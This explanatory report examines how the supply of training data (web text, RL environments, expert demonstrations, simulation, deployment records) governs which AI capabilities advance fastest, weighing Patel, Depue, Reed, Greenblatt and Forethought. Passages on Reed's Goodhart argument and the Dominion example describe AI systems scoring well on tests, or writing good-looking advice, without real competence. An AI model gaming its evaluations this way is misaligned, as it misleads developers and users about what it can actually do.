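# How the supply of training data shapes which AI capabilities advance fastest

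## Where training data comes from and why the supply differs by domain

Training data is the set of examples from which an artificial intelligence system learns. Today's chatbots and coding agents run on neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the output for a given input. Developers start with arbitrary weights and use an algorithm to adjust them, based on the examples, until the outputs improve. The abilities of the finished network, called a model, depend on the developers' computing power, their methods, and the examples they could obtain.

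Most training examples have come from the public internet, which is large, finite and uneven. It contains vast quantities of code, for example, but very little about how auditors come to doubt a client's explanation. Developers now make a growing share of their training data for particular domains, and some domains are far better suited to this than others.

### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather text and cut it into tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step trillions of times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 33 trillion tokens for the larger version of its latest model, according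 to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The result is what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

In pretraining, the text itself provides the answers, so nobody has to label it. Pretraining does need a large supply of existing records, and this limits what a model can learn, because people mostly publish results and leave out the work that led to them.

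Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, and in it the model produces its own examples. Developers give the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that the steps in the high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers have to supply the task, the software world in which it takes place and the verifier, which together make up an RL environment.

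The American company Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks for its Beam model, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records no plateau in capability as the computing power for this stage grew. The tasks covered software engineering, command-line use, mathematics and science, competitive programming, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use. A program can check the results of many of these tasks.

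RL also depends on pretraining. If every attempt at a task fails, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce, so RL may be unable to teach a skill that is wholly absent from pretraining. Even a successful attempt that lasts many hours may yield only a single pass mark. Partly for these reasons, developers have begun adding records of models performing tasks to earlier stages of training. DeepSeek added them midway through training. The South Korean company SK Telecom "substantially increased" the share of tool-use records and software-engineering data in its pretraining mix (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

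### How much public text exists

The best-known estimate of how much public text humans have written comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

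Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of web text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounted for the uncertainty in each number, gave a median of 510 trillion. They then made two corrections that roughly cancel. Much of the web is junk, and earlier filtering experiments suggested that developers could keep only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing performance. On the other hand, a model can learn from several passes over the same text, which they counted as multiplying the stock by three to five.

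For the demand side they combined two projections. One extended the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other worked from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) per token, and the most efficient use of a fixed computing budget, at least for the standard model designs of the time, takes about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of *C* operations therefore calls for

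*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

tokens. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens, close to the whole stock, and Epoch AI expected a training run of that size in 2028. Many developers "overtrain", however: they give a smaller model more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. With fivefold overtraining the date moved to 2027, and with hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

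In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had assumed that only about 10 trillion tokens were good enough, with books and scientific papers making up around half. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could beat such curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating data in training did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimated stock therefore depends partly on how well developers can use the available text.

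### The forecast against events

The forecast window opened this year, so a comparison is possible. Tramel (2026), in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, collected the published training-set sizes of open-weight models, the kind that anyone can download. Adding two later technical reports gives this picture:

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | Tramel |
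| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40 trillion | Tramel |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion | Tramel |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | Tramel |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | November 2026 | 23.8 trillion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Training sets grew quickly until the spring of 2025, then stopped at a little over a tenth of the estimated stock. If the largest had grown 2.4-fold a year from the forecast's 2024 baseline of 10 trillion tokens, they would now hold nearly 60 trillion. The leading closed laboratories seldom publish these figures, so their training sets may be larger.

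These totals overstate how much human writing the models were trained on. Some count the same text more than once, and some include text that other models wrote. Tramel lists 8 trillion such "synthetic" tokens among the 17 trillion for Arcee's Trinity Large model, whereas Meta reported using none for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of the web pages it collects, because models that train on too much of it can degrade.

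*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways than longer pretraining to turn computing power into performance. A lack of text does not seem to be the main reason. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the level at which its researchers expected the text to run out. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, closing that gap would take a little under three years.

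The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) gives a much lower estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and states that models are already approaching the limit. Epoch AI had a similar estimate in 2022, before the findings on filtering and repetition, and several developers have since trained on two to four times as many tokens. The figure is hard to accept as a ceiling, though it may be a fair count of the very best material.

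Developers could stretch the supply of text in several ways. Because computing power grows much faster than web text, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to get more from a fixed amount of data in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They found that simply repeating the data and enlarging the model eventually leads to overfitting, in which a model fits its examples too closely and does worse on new text. A much stronger penalty on large weights, about 30 times the usual setting, let larger models keep improving on the same data. Private messages and closed social platforms hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using them would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubted that developers could do so lawfully. They also estimated that paying ten million people to type all day for a year would produce some 70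 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Paying people to write general text is an impractical way to expand the supply of training data, but paying a few people to write down information that no web page contains can be worthwhile. Token counts don't measure whether text adds such information.

### Three kinds of shortage

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, credits Herbie Bradley with distinguishing three kinds of data shortage. Developers lack *quantity* when they have good examples of a skill but need more, such as further programming environments at a difficulty they already cover. They lack *quality* when their examples show the right skill at too low a level. In mathematics, the remedy would be step-by-step solutions to hard problems, written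 by experts. They lack *coverage* when the data do not show the skill at all. Forethought's example is a collection of finished financial models in Excel, which may contain thousands of excellent spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

More web text helps with the first of these but does little for the last. Coverage can also vary within a single occupation. AI research, for example, has produced plenty of code but far less evidence of how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run.

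### Four ways to make new data

Developers fill such gaps mainly by checking a model's answers automatically, simulating the domain, recording deployed systems at work, or paying experts. Preparing a company's annual accounts shows how much the results differ. Someone has to classify a year of transactions, reconcile them with the bank's records, estimate what isn't yet known, such as which customers will never pay, and produce statements that an auditor will accept. The web has plenty of published accounts and accounting textbooks but few of the ledgers, queries and discarded drafts behind the accounts, so the shortage is mostly one of coverage.

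Some accounting work can be checked automatically. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, the cash figure must agree with the bank statement, and the subtotals must add up. A developer could have a model prepare thousands of sets of accounts and reward it for those that pass, at almost no cost per attempt. But a model that recorded a repair bill as new equipment would pass all three tests and overstate the year's profit. Villalobos and colleagues found that synthetic data gave the most promising results in mathematics, programming and games, where automatic checks miss few such errors. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

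Simulation could help train a model to catch accounting errors, such as a wrongly recorded repair bill. The developer invents a company with a ledger, a bank feed, suppliers who send their invoices late and a finance director who answers questions by email. Because the developer invented the transactions, they know what each one was and can plant errors for the model to find. The model can then practise the year-end accounts as often as the computing budget allows. However, real ledgers contain errors that no designer thought of, so a model may do worse on them than it did in the simulation, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap.

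Deployment produces data from real work. When accountants use an AI system for a client, the records show which entries they corrected and what the auditor queried. Months later, they also show whether the doubtful customer paid, which neither a balance check nor an invented company could reveal. These records accumulate only as fast as the business operates, and they are confidential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may get past a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by training models on their own interactions in simulation and in the real world. In accounting, a simulated year-end might take minutes, while a real one happens once a year.

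The last option is to pay an accountant either to record their screen while preparing a set of accounts and explaining each choice, or to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model can use to grade the result. This addresses the missing coverage directly, but it costs a professional's hourly rate. OpenAI has reportedly done something similar in a project called Mercury, in which former investment bankers build financial models as demonstrations.

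Programming has all four advantages. Tests run automatically, a computer can host a realistic copy of a software project, coding tools are already widely used, and experts work in a form that is easy to record. Accounting has each advantage to some degree. Nursing on a hospital ward has little of any of them because a program can check only a small part of the work, a simulation would have to reproduce patients' bodies and moods, and the records are among the most private.

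If the supply of data governs progress, AI should improve fastest in programming, less evenly in accounting and slowest in hospital care. Developers may also put the most effort where customers pay the most, which could produce the same order. Skill from one domain may carry over into another that has little data, and better learning methods may reduce the amount that any domain needs. The ease of making data in a domain may therefore be only one of several influences on how fast AI improves there.

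## The case that each domain advances only as fast as its data

Several close observers of AI believe that the supply of data decides which abilities improve and how fast. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) sets out their shared view that models are good at what their training data covers, and that developers have improved them mainly by widening that coverage. They disagree about the data that is still missing. The AI researcher Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, argues that developers can collect it, at enormous expense. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most of it will not exist until people put AI systems to work across the economy.

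### Data as the engine of recent progress

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, treats RL as a way of making data, in which a developer uses computing power to find good rollouts that then serve as training examples. On this account, developers still depended on data after they turned to RL. They could now make it, but the process needs some data to start with.

The verifier can pick out a good rollout only if the model produces one. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of succeeding at a task on any one attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

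1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model succeeds in one rollout in a thousand on average, a thousand rollouts have a 63% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds in one in a million, the chance is 0.1%, and nearly all the computing power is wasted. Demonstrations by human experts can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Patel argues that developers therefore need "mind-stretching amounts" of these demonstrations for every skill they want a model to have.

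Companies that recruit these experts, such as Mercor and Surge, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for consultants to write template market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, rubrics and explanations of their reasoning. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* also identifies the bottleneck as experts' tacit knowledge, which is what they know how to do but have never written down. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the job listings support it too.

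Patel's main evidence that data matters more than clever methods is how quickly rivals catch up. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can train on a finished model's answers, which is called distillation, but those answers don't reveal training tricks or details of the architecture. If progress depended mostly on those tricks, Patel reasons, rivals would be further behind.

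That inference is weaker than it looks, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change employers. Six months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had himself explained the closeness of the race differently, attributing it to some force he could not identify, perhaps poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering.

In the December essay, Patel also argued from what developers buy. They pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas a new employee picks up unfamiliar software on the job. He reasoned that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn as people do, and inferred that developers expect models to keep generalizing poorly. They may, but a company that expected much better learners in three years would still have good reason to sell a model that can use Excel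 this year.

### Data that money can buy

Depue calls the internet a one-time subsidy. Over decades, people unintentionally assembled a nearly perfect training set of books, papers, discussions, images and videos, and he thinks AI would have made very little progress without it. RL helped somewhat when new text began to run short. But developers also took the mathematics and coding problems for RL from the web, and Depue writes that they are quickly running out of hard ones. He observes that where models still do badly, the web almost always has little relevant data, because the data is private, expensive, undigitized or non-existent.

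Much of the knowledge missing from the web is tacit or concerns undocumented procedures, and it exists only inside organisations or in people's heads. Reboot's *Automation's appetite for human traces* notes that nobody can scrape records of how experts work from the internet in bulk.

Depue thinks this unrecorded knowledge is the only large thing missing. He believes that pretraining and RL, with minimal algorithmic progress and more computing power, are enough for models to learn most economically valuable work. He expects software, mathematics and most of the economy to be like chess, which machines mastered without the general intelligence people once assumed they would need. The pace of automation would then be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it". If accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks had as much data coverage as code, he writes, today's models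 would surely be as good at them as they are at software engineering.

Depue argues that obscure data becomes more valuable as models improve. He appeals to the O-ring theory in economics, which holds that when every part of a process has to work, one weak part can ruin the whole. An AI system that can prepare all of a company's accounts except its foreign-currency contracts still needs an accountant. A dataset on those contracts might raise the system's score by only 1%, but it would let the system do the whole job. Depue therefore expects developers to keep paying for increasingly specialized records, and to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

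He would start with a list of the data developers have and lack. Developers would then predict what a model in 2030 will still do badly and work backwards to what they should collect now. They could license private archives, buy whole companies for their records, persuade important firms to stop deleting old files, or run businesses at a loss to get the data.

Depue's claim about law and accounting is hard to test. It assumes that equal coverage would include equal material for RL, but collecting more legal files does not make legal advice as easy to check as code. Depue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection, but he also mentions dedicated research teams, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

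Depue's view of competition also conflicts with Patel's. Depue expects exclusive data to become a major advantage, with models growing less alike as each developer trains on its own collection. Patel believes rivals can distill the results within months. If he is right, a developer that spends billions on collecting data is partly paying for its competitors' models, which would weaken the incentive to collect on the scale Depue has in mind.

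### Data that only use creates

Reed argues against a popular forecast that AI systems will learn to do AI research, improve themselves inside a data centre and reach superintelligence within about a year, whether or not the rest of the economy has adopted them. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, warns that his claims are "bombastic" and often flippant, but his argument is orderly. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. He argues that an AI system that improved itself in isolation would score ever higher on its developer's tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

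Reed believes that models become good at what they practise, rather than accumulating a single general intelligence that applies everywhere. He notes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's account of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that if RL taught broad ability, the AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. This is an argument from silence, and he concedes in a note that Mechanize itself appears to expect broader generalization.

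According to Reed, the data developers have for most tasks is writing about the task: descriptions, commentary and advice. A model could predict every word of a presidential biography without learning how to become president. He compares this to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, developing AI for coding would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He claims that most kinds of work are in that position today.

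Reed illustrates the gap with Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of published strategy advice from players. He reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good over strategies that win. The example clearly shows the difference between describing a game and playing it well, but it doesn't show that practice data is hard to make. Dominion has exact rules and a definite winner, so a developer who cared enough could have a program play against itself millions of times, as AlphaZero did with chess.

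Reed therefore has to explain why the same method would fail for real work, and he gives two reasons. The first is that a system in a data centre cannot tell whether it is improving at a skill if it never sees the true outcome. A developer could write a test of the ability to win a presidential election, but only voters can decide whether a candidate has it. Even in software, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

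Reed's other reason, which he calls more fundamental and more speculative, comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, who reveal it by what they buy, sell and refuse. Reed acknowledges that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Applied to AI, it means that there is no fact about whether customers will pay for a new product until the product goes on sale. No simulator, however intelligent, could generate that fact, because its designer would have to build in the preferences that the simulation was supposed to discover. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, where the strategies he plans alone for weeks fail within about five minutes of sitting down with other players.

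Hayek's argument is strong on particular facts and weaker on skill. A new human manager doesn't know how customers will respond to a price rise either, but she may still be good at the job because she knows how to find out and adjust. The argument shows that anyone, human or machine, has to act in a market to learn what customers want, but not that an AI system needs thousands of earlier deployments before it can manage competently. It also applies much better to launching a product than to preparing a tax return, where the rules are fixed in advance and customers' tastes hardly matter.

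Reed anticipates a version of this reply, in which automated researchers might design a system that knows little when it leaves the data centre but learns extremely fast, an ability called continual learning. He answers that these researchers could not tell good learning algorithms from bad ones without testing them on a varied set of real problems. He draws on Herbie Bradley, who describes himself as an AI policy researcher in *About AI Pathways* (2025) and who has warned against treating an AI laboratory as a "black box separate from the world".

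Reed also credits Bradley with pointing out that work may change as AI spreads. Once a model drafts every routine contract, lawyers will spend their time on what it cannot do, and earlier recordings will contain little of that work. A developer would have to keep deploying its systems to find out what the next task is.

Bradley's own earlier remarks are closer to Depue's position than to Reed's. According to a reply that is evidently his, in a 2025 exchange with readers on his blog, AI Pathways, existing methods could go very far, even to automated AI researchers, with "a huge amount of schlep [tedious labour] and grind to get good data". Another reply there notes that one laboratory could train models for different occupations and then merge them with almost no downside. Domain-by-domain progress could therefore still produce a single general product.

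Reed says that the one alternative to deployment is for an AI company to recreate parts of the economy itself. It could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Depue proposes something close to this, but Reed expects it to be slow as well as expensive. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) gives his example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, he suspects the developer would need months of recordings to begin. He also suspects that the first attempt at training would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He estimates that these delays could add several years.

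### Why software comes first on either account

Depue and Reed both expect software to lead, but for different reasons. Depue expects it to lead because programmers happened to put their work online, along with many problems that a computer could grade. In Depue's view, other occupations are behind because nobody recorded their work in a comparable way, and a large enough collection effort could fix that.

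Reed thinks the advantage lies in the nature of code. A public repository contains the program itself, so a model that learns to predict the text is learning to do the task, whereas a book about negotiation only describes the task. He also observes that AI companies use their own models for coding, so they can see how well the models do without persuading anyone else to share data. If he is right, recording other occupations more thoroughly would help less than Depue hopes, because much of what matters in them never takes the form of text.

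The claim that the text is the task holds better for writing code than for software engineering. A repository records each change to a program but seldom the meeting where the team decided to drop a feature. Reed accepts that even superb coding agents could not yet fully replace a software engineer. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because they face problems every day that are very different from any training data.

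Text alone also doesn't explain why code is so far ahead. Drafting a contract is as much a textual task as writing a program. But a faulty program usually fails within seconds, while a badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute years later. Reed seems to need this difference in feedback, as well as the difference in text, to explain code's lead.

### What each view predicts for other work

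In law the two views are fairly close, at least at first. If Depue is right, legal advice should improve sharply once a developer obtains enough drafts, case files and recorded reasoning, even if few law firms are using AI by then. Patel makes a narrower claim. He thinks developers can train for an occupation's common tasks in advance, even very inefficiently, because they spread the cost over billions of uses. Models would then handle standard filings well before unusual disputes. Reed also exempts some legal work from his argument, because AI companies' own lawyers can try out the models. He would expect negotiation and strategy to improve only once models work with real clients and opponents.

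Depue and Reed disagree more sharply about management. Depue makes no separate forecast for it, but he says developers should collect undocumented company processes, which implies that a large enough archive of meetings, messages and decisions would teach a model to manage. Reed doubts that an isolated system could run a Fortune 500 company, however much it had improved itself. His position is strengthened by the fact that the archive shows only what happened after the decisions managers made, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

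Medicine has data for some problems but not for others. Depue predicts that models could become as good at many medical tasks as they are at coding, and hospitals already hold data such as notes, scans and test results. But nobody has data on whether an untried drug slows Alzheimer's disease until somebody runs the trial. Reed lists curing Alzheimer's among the things a data centre full of brilliant AI systems could not do alone.

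Even for routine laboratory work, training data can be hard to collect. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work had lately involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and has hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training process for every one would cost more than it saved. In December 2025 he took this to mean that no fixed set of pre-trained skills could automate even a single job. By June 2026 he accepted that some jobs are predictable enough and that the answer depends on the job. Depue's O-ring argument implies that even small tasks can be worth automating, because the employer still has to hire a person until the last one is automated. Which of them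 is right depends on how many customers share each task. Thousands of companies have similar foreign-currency contracts, but a model trained on one laboratory's slides may be useful only to that laboratory.

All three expect manual work to lag. Depue expects it to follow the same path about three years behind, once developers have gathered the data. Reed's reasoning implies slower, less predictable progress, because robots have to be at work to generate most of the data they need, and they have to be reasonably capable before anyone will employ them. Patel blames the learning methods. The hardware is adequate, since people can quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. Developers have to send robots into a thousand homes to learn to fold laundry only because the software learns much less efficiently than a human operator.

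### Whether more efficient learning would help

Patel's remark about robots points to a disagreement over why models need so much data, which is separate from the choice between collecting data and deploying systems. He attributes the need to poor learning methods, and thinks a learner as efficient as a person would largely solve robotics and make most of today's purpose-built training data unnecessary. He still expects experience to matter once such a learner exists, and imagines many copies of a model working in different jobs and sending what they learn back to a shared model.

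Depue would welcome better methods but does not plan around them, because fundamental progress is slow and hard to predict while the current approach already works. He also agrees with Reed that even an efficiency gain of many orders of magnitude achieves nothing if there is no relevant data.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on there being no examples at all. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would be useless to a model with no examples of a task, but it would make a hundred recordings as useful as a hundred thousand. Both men describe many kinds of work as absent from the web, yet Depue also insists that much of the missing knowledge sits in private files or in the heads of people whom a developer could hire. Where that is true, better learning methods would reduce how much data developers have to collect, making Depue's huge programme cheaper and faster. Reed's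 argument is strongest where the outcome depends on how other people react to something new, such as an election campaign or an unfamiliar product. It is much weaker for an occupation like accounting, because thousands of people already do the job and could demonstrate it.

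## The case that research and better learning methods will overcome data shortages

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks Patel overrates how much human experts contribute to AI progress. They debated the question in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt estimates that if every AI company held its spending on data that human experts write or label at about $100 million a year, progress would be less than 25% slower, so what now takes a year would take at most 16 months.

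Forethought argues that future AI systems that do AI research themselves would invent learning methods that need far less data, so shortages would delay rapid progress but not prevent it.

### Spending on data and on computing power

Greenblatt's $100 million cap would be a severe cut. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Some of that money pays for engineering, but the cap could still remove most of the total. In the debate, Greenblatt made the milder claim that losing the last two doublings of expert data, or three-quarters of the total, would not make a huge difference. A fall from $1 billion to $100 million would be a loss of nine-tenths. Even so, $100 million would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 tasks at the $200 to $2,000 per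 task that interviewees usually quoted.

He reasons partly from budgets, and roughly estimates that companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. Anthropic's total computing bill, which includes running models for customers, reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

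Greenblatt adds that direct spending on data isn't growing very fast, but the growth is slow only by the AI industry's standards. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. By comparison, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year.

Patel pointed out that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which suggests that good expert data is valuable. Greenblatt replied that, judged by spending, computing power must matter far more. Patel then compared data to oil, which accounts for about 1.5% of GDP although the economy would stop without it.

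Which of them is right depends on how well other inputs can replace expert data. Suppose that companies divide their budgets sensibly, and that computing power can partly stand in for data in the way economists' standard Cobb–Douglas formula assumes. The rate of progress *P* then depends on computing power *C* and data *D* as

*P* ∝ *C*¹⁻ˢ × *D*ˢ

where *s* is data's share of what companies spend on the two. If they spend 20 times as much on computing power, *s* is about 0.05, and a tenfold cut in data slows progress by about 10%. If they spend 10 times as much, the slowdown is about 19%. Both results are below Greenblatt's 25%, but the formula takes for granted the substitution that Patel denies. If data is more like oil, a small share of the budget is no guide to the damage from a large cut.

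Chinese developers offer a rough real-world comparison. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That averages about $83 million each, a little under Greenblatt's cap, and their models are not far behind the best American ones. But they may also buy data in China, and Transformer notes that Anthropic has accused three of them of training on its models' answers. If they did, those three benefited from expert data that an American company had paid for.

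### Who makes the training tasks

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as spending on data. Greenblatt separates paying people to write examples from research into better ways of producing and selecting them, and his cap applies only to the first. He counts finding a better way to filter web pages as research, because researchers can do it without understanding the individual pages.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, took a publicly documented recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They measured how much less computing power the newer versions needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The Dwarkesh Podcast reports that better data cut the computing power needed 12-fold, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

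Patel is therefore right that data has mattered a great deal, at least in small models. But most of the newer collections were better selections from the same web crawl, and the experiment did not test expert-written data. Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could improve data this way by training models on different selections and comparing the results. Their gains would be limited because filtering does not add new text. Larger models may also gain less from filtering because they have more capacity to absorb mediocre text without harm.

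Greenblatt credits recent gains in RL mainly to developers learning which environments to build and to AI systems helping to build them. For example, a developer could have one model hide a subtle bug in a training program, ask another to find it, and score the answer against the known location. He thinks most human labelling requires generally sound judgement but doesn't require the labeller to know more than the model.

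Greenblatt offers a thought experiment to separate the effect of better methods from that of more human experts. One team trains a model with today's methods, help from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and very few human experts. The other has a huge number of experts but only the methods of 2024. Greenblatt expects the first team to do quite well. He concedes that the comparison is messy, since Mythos 5 might not be able to help build a model more capable than itself.

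People who build environments give a less encouraging account. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs supplies several leading developers, told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits the work. Teaching models to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files requires experts in such attacks, and there are few good ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher complained that some developers have AI write buggy copies of websites, which produces many useless environments. AI clearly makes environments cheaper to produce, but it helps much less if people still have to check which ones work.

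Greenblatt's last reason is that models improve even in domains where developers have bought little expert data. He notes that Anthropic does not seem to employ many mathematicians or security experts as labellers, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics and security. Depue, by contrast, credits the success in cybersecurity to focused data collection. Greenblatt would bet that a random sample of Mythos's training environments looks very different from the work people give it, and that transfer bridges most of that gap.

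### Automating AI research

Forethought divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers keep improving today's methods until AI systems match humans at AI research. In the second, called a software intelligence explosion, those systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate inside a data centre, without matching growth in hardware. In the third, AI learns thousands of other jobs across the economy.

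Forethought considers a damaging shortage plausible in the first phase. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce what developers gain from more pretraining. The lack of data on research judgement could be a bigger problem. If RL continues to generalize poorly, developers may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job, by recording screens or building many environments. Forethought is optimistic about what happens after this phase, but does not try to show that the phase itself will go quickly.

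Greenblatt also argues that developers can turn much of AI research into small tasks with automatic scores. For example, a developer might give a model eight chips and ask it to train a small network to a set standard faster than before. A researcher trying to double training speed can see when they are halfway there, whereas mathematicians often can't tell whether they are close to a proof. Separate improvements also tend to add up. Once models do real research for the developer, the successes from that work can become further training examples.

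Greenblatt acknowledges that the weak point is deciding what to include in very large training runs, because a company gets only a few attempts. Patel raised a related problem, using the example of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance improves with more computing power and data. They were enormously useful, but a model rewarded for speeding up one small training run would have earned little reward for looking for them. Greenblatt thinks such ideas are simple compared with the deep abstractions of mathematics, and that practical intuition about experiments matters more.

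Success on small tasks may not transfer to real research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, considers it plausible that AI agents can solve many textbook research problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. Greenblatt himself expects transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing", and he expects full automation around 2030 or 2031.

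### Whether progress can accelerate without human data

Forethought defines the start of the explosion as the point when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. It does not expect the quantity of data to matter much after that. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, meaning the same abilities for less computing power and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

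A simple model shows what acceleration requires. Let *R* be all the research effort so far, and suppose that each doubling of *R* doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times. When AI systems do the research, better software means more research per month, so that

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *R*ʳ

where *k* sets the overall speed. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it is below 1, each takes longer.

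Past efficiency gains may overstate *r*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used in training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run and multiplies it a thousandfold in a large one. If much past progress came from such methods, it depended on hardware growth that would be largely absent during the explosion.

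Forethought accepts that this could halve *r* and prevent acceleration, but classes it as a shortage of computing power. This classification is reasonable, but it means the paper's conclusion about data could hold even if no explosion occurs. In one estimate described in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the effective returns to research are below 1 once computing limits are included.

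Data quality is a separate problem. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and Forethought finds this quite plausible. So far, developers have mostly improved data by bringing it closer to what the best humans can do. They filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations and have models rebuild human-written software. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data developers can readily get this way.

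Once AI matches the best human work, there is no better human work to collect. An AI system would have to think for a long time to produce a demonstration better than any it had seen, or design tasks that require better software than anyone has written. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Human experts already build tasks that they can check but couldn't complete themselves. AlphaZero is a clear precedent because it surpassed human chess players by learning from its own games, although in chess the result of every game can be checked perfectly.

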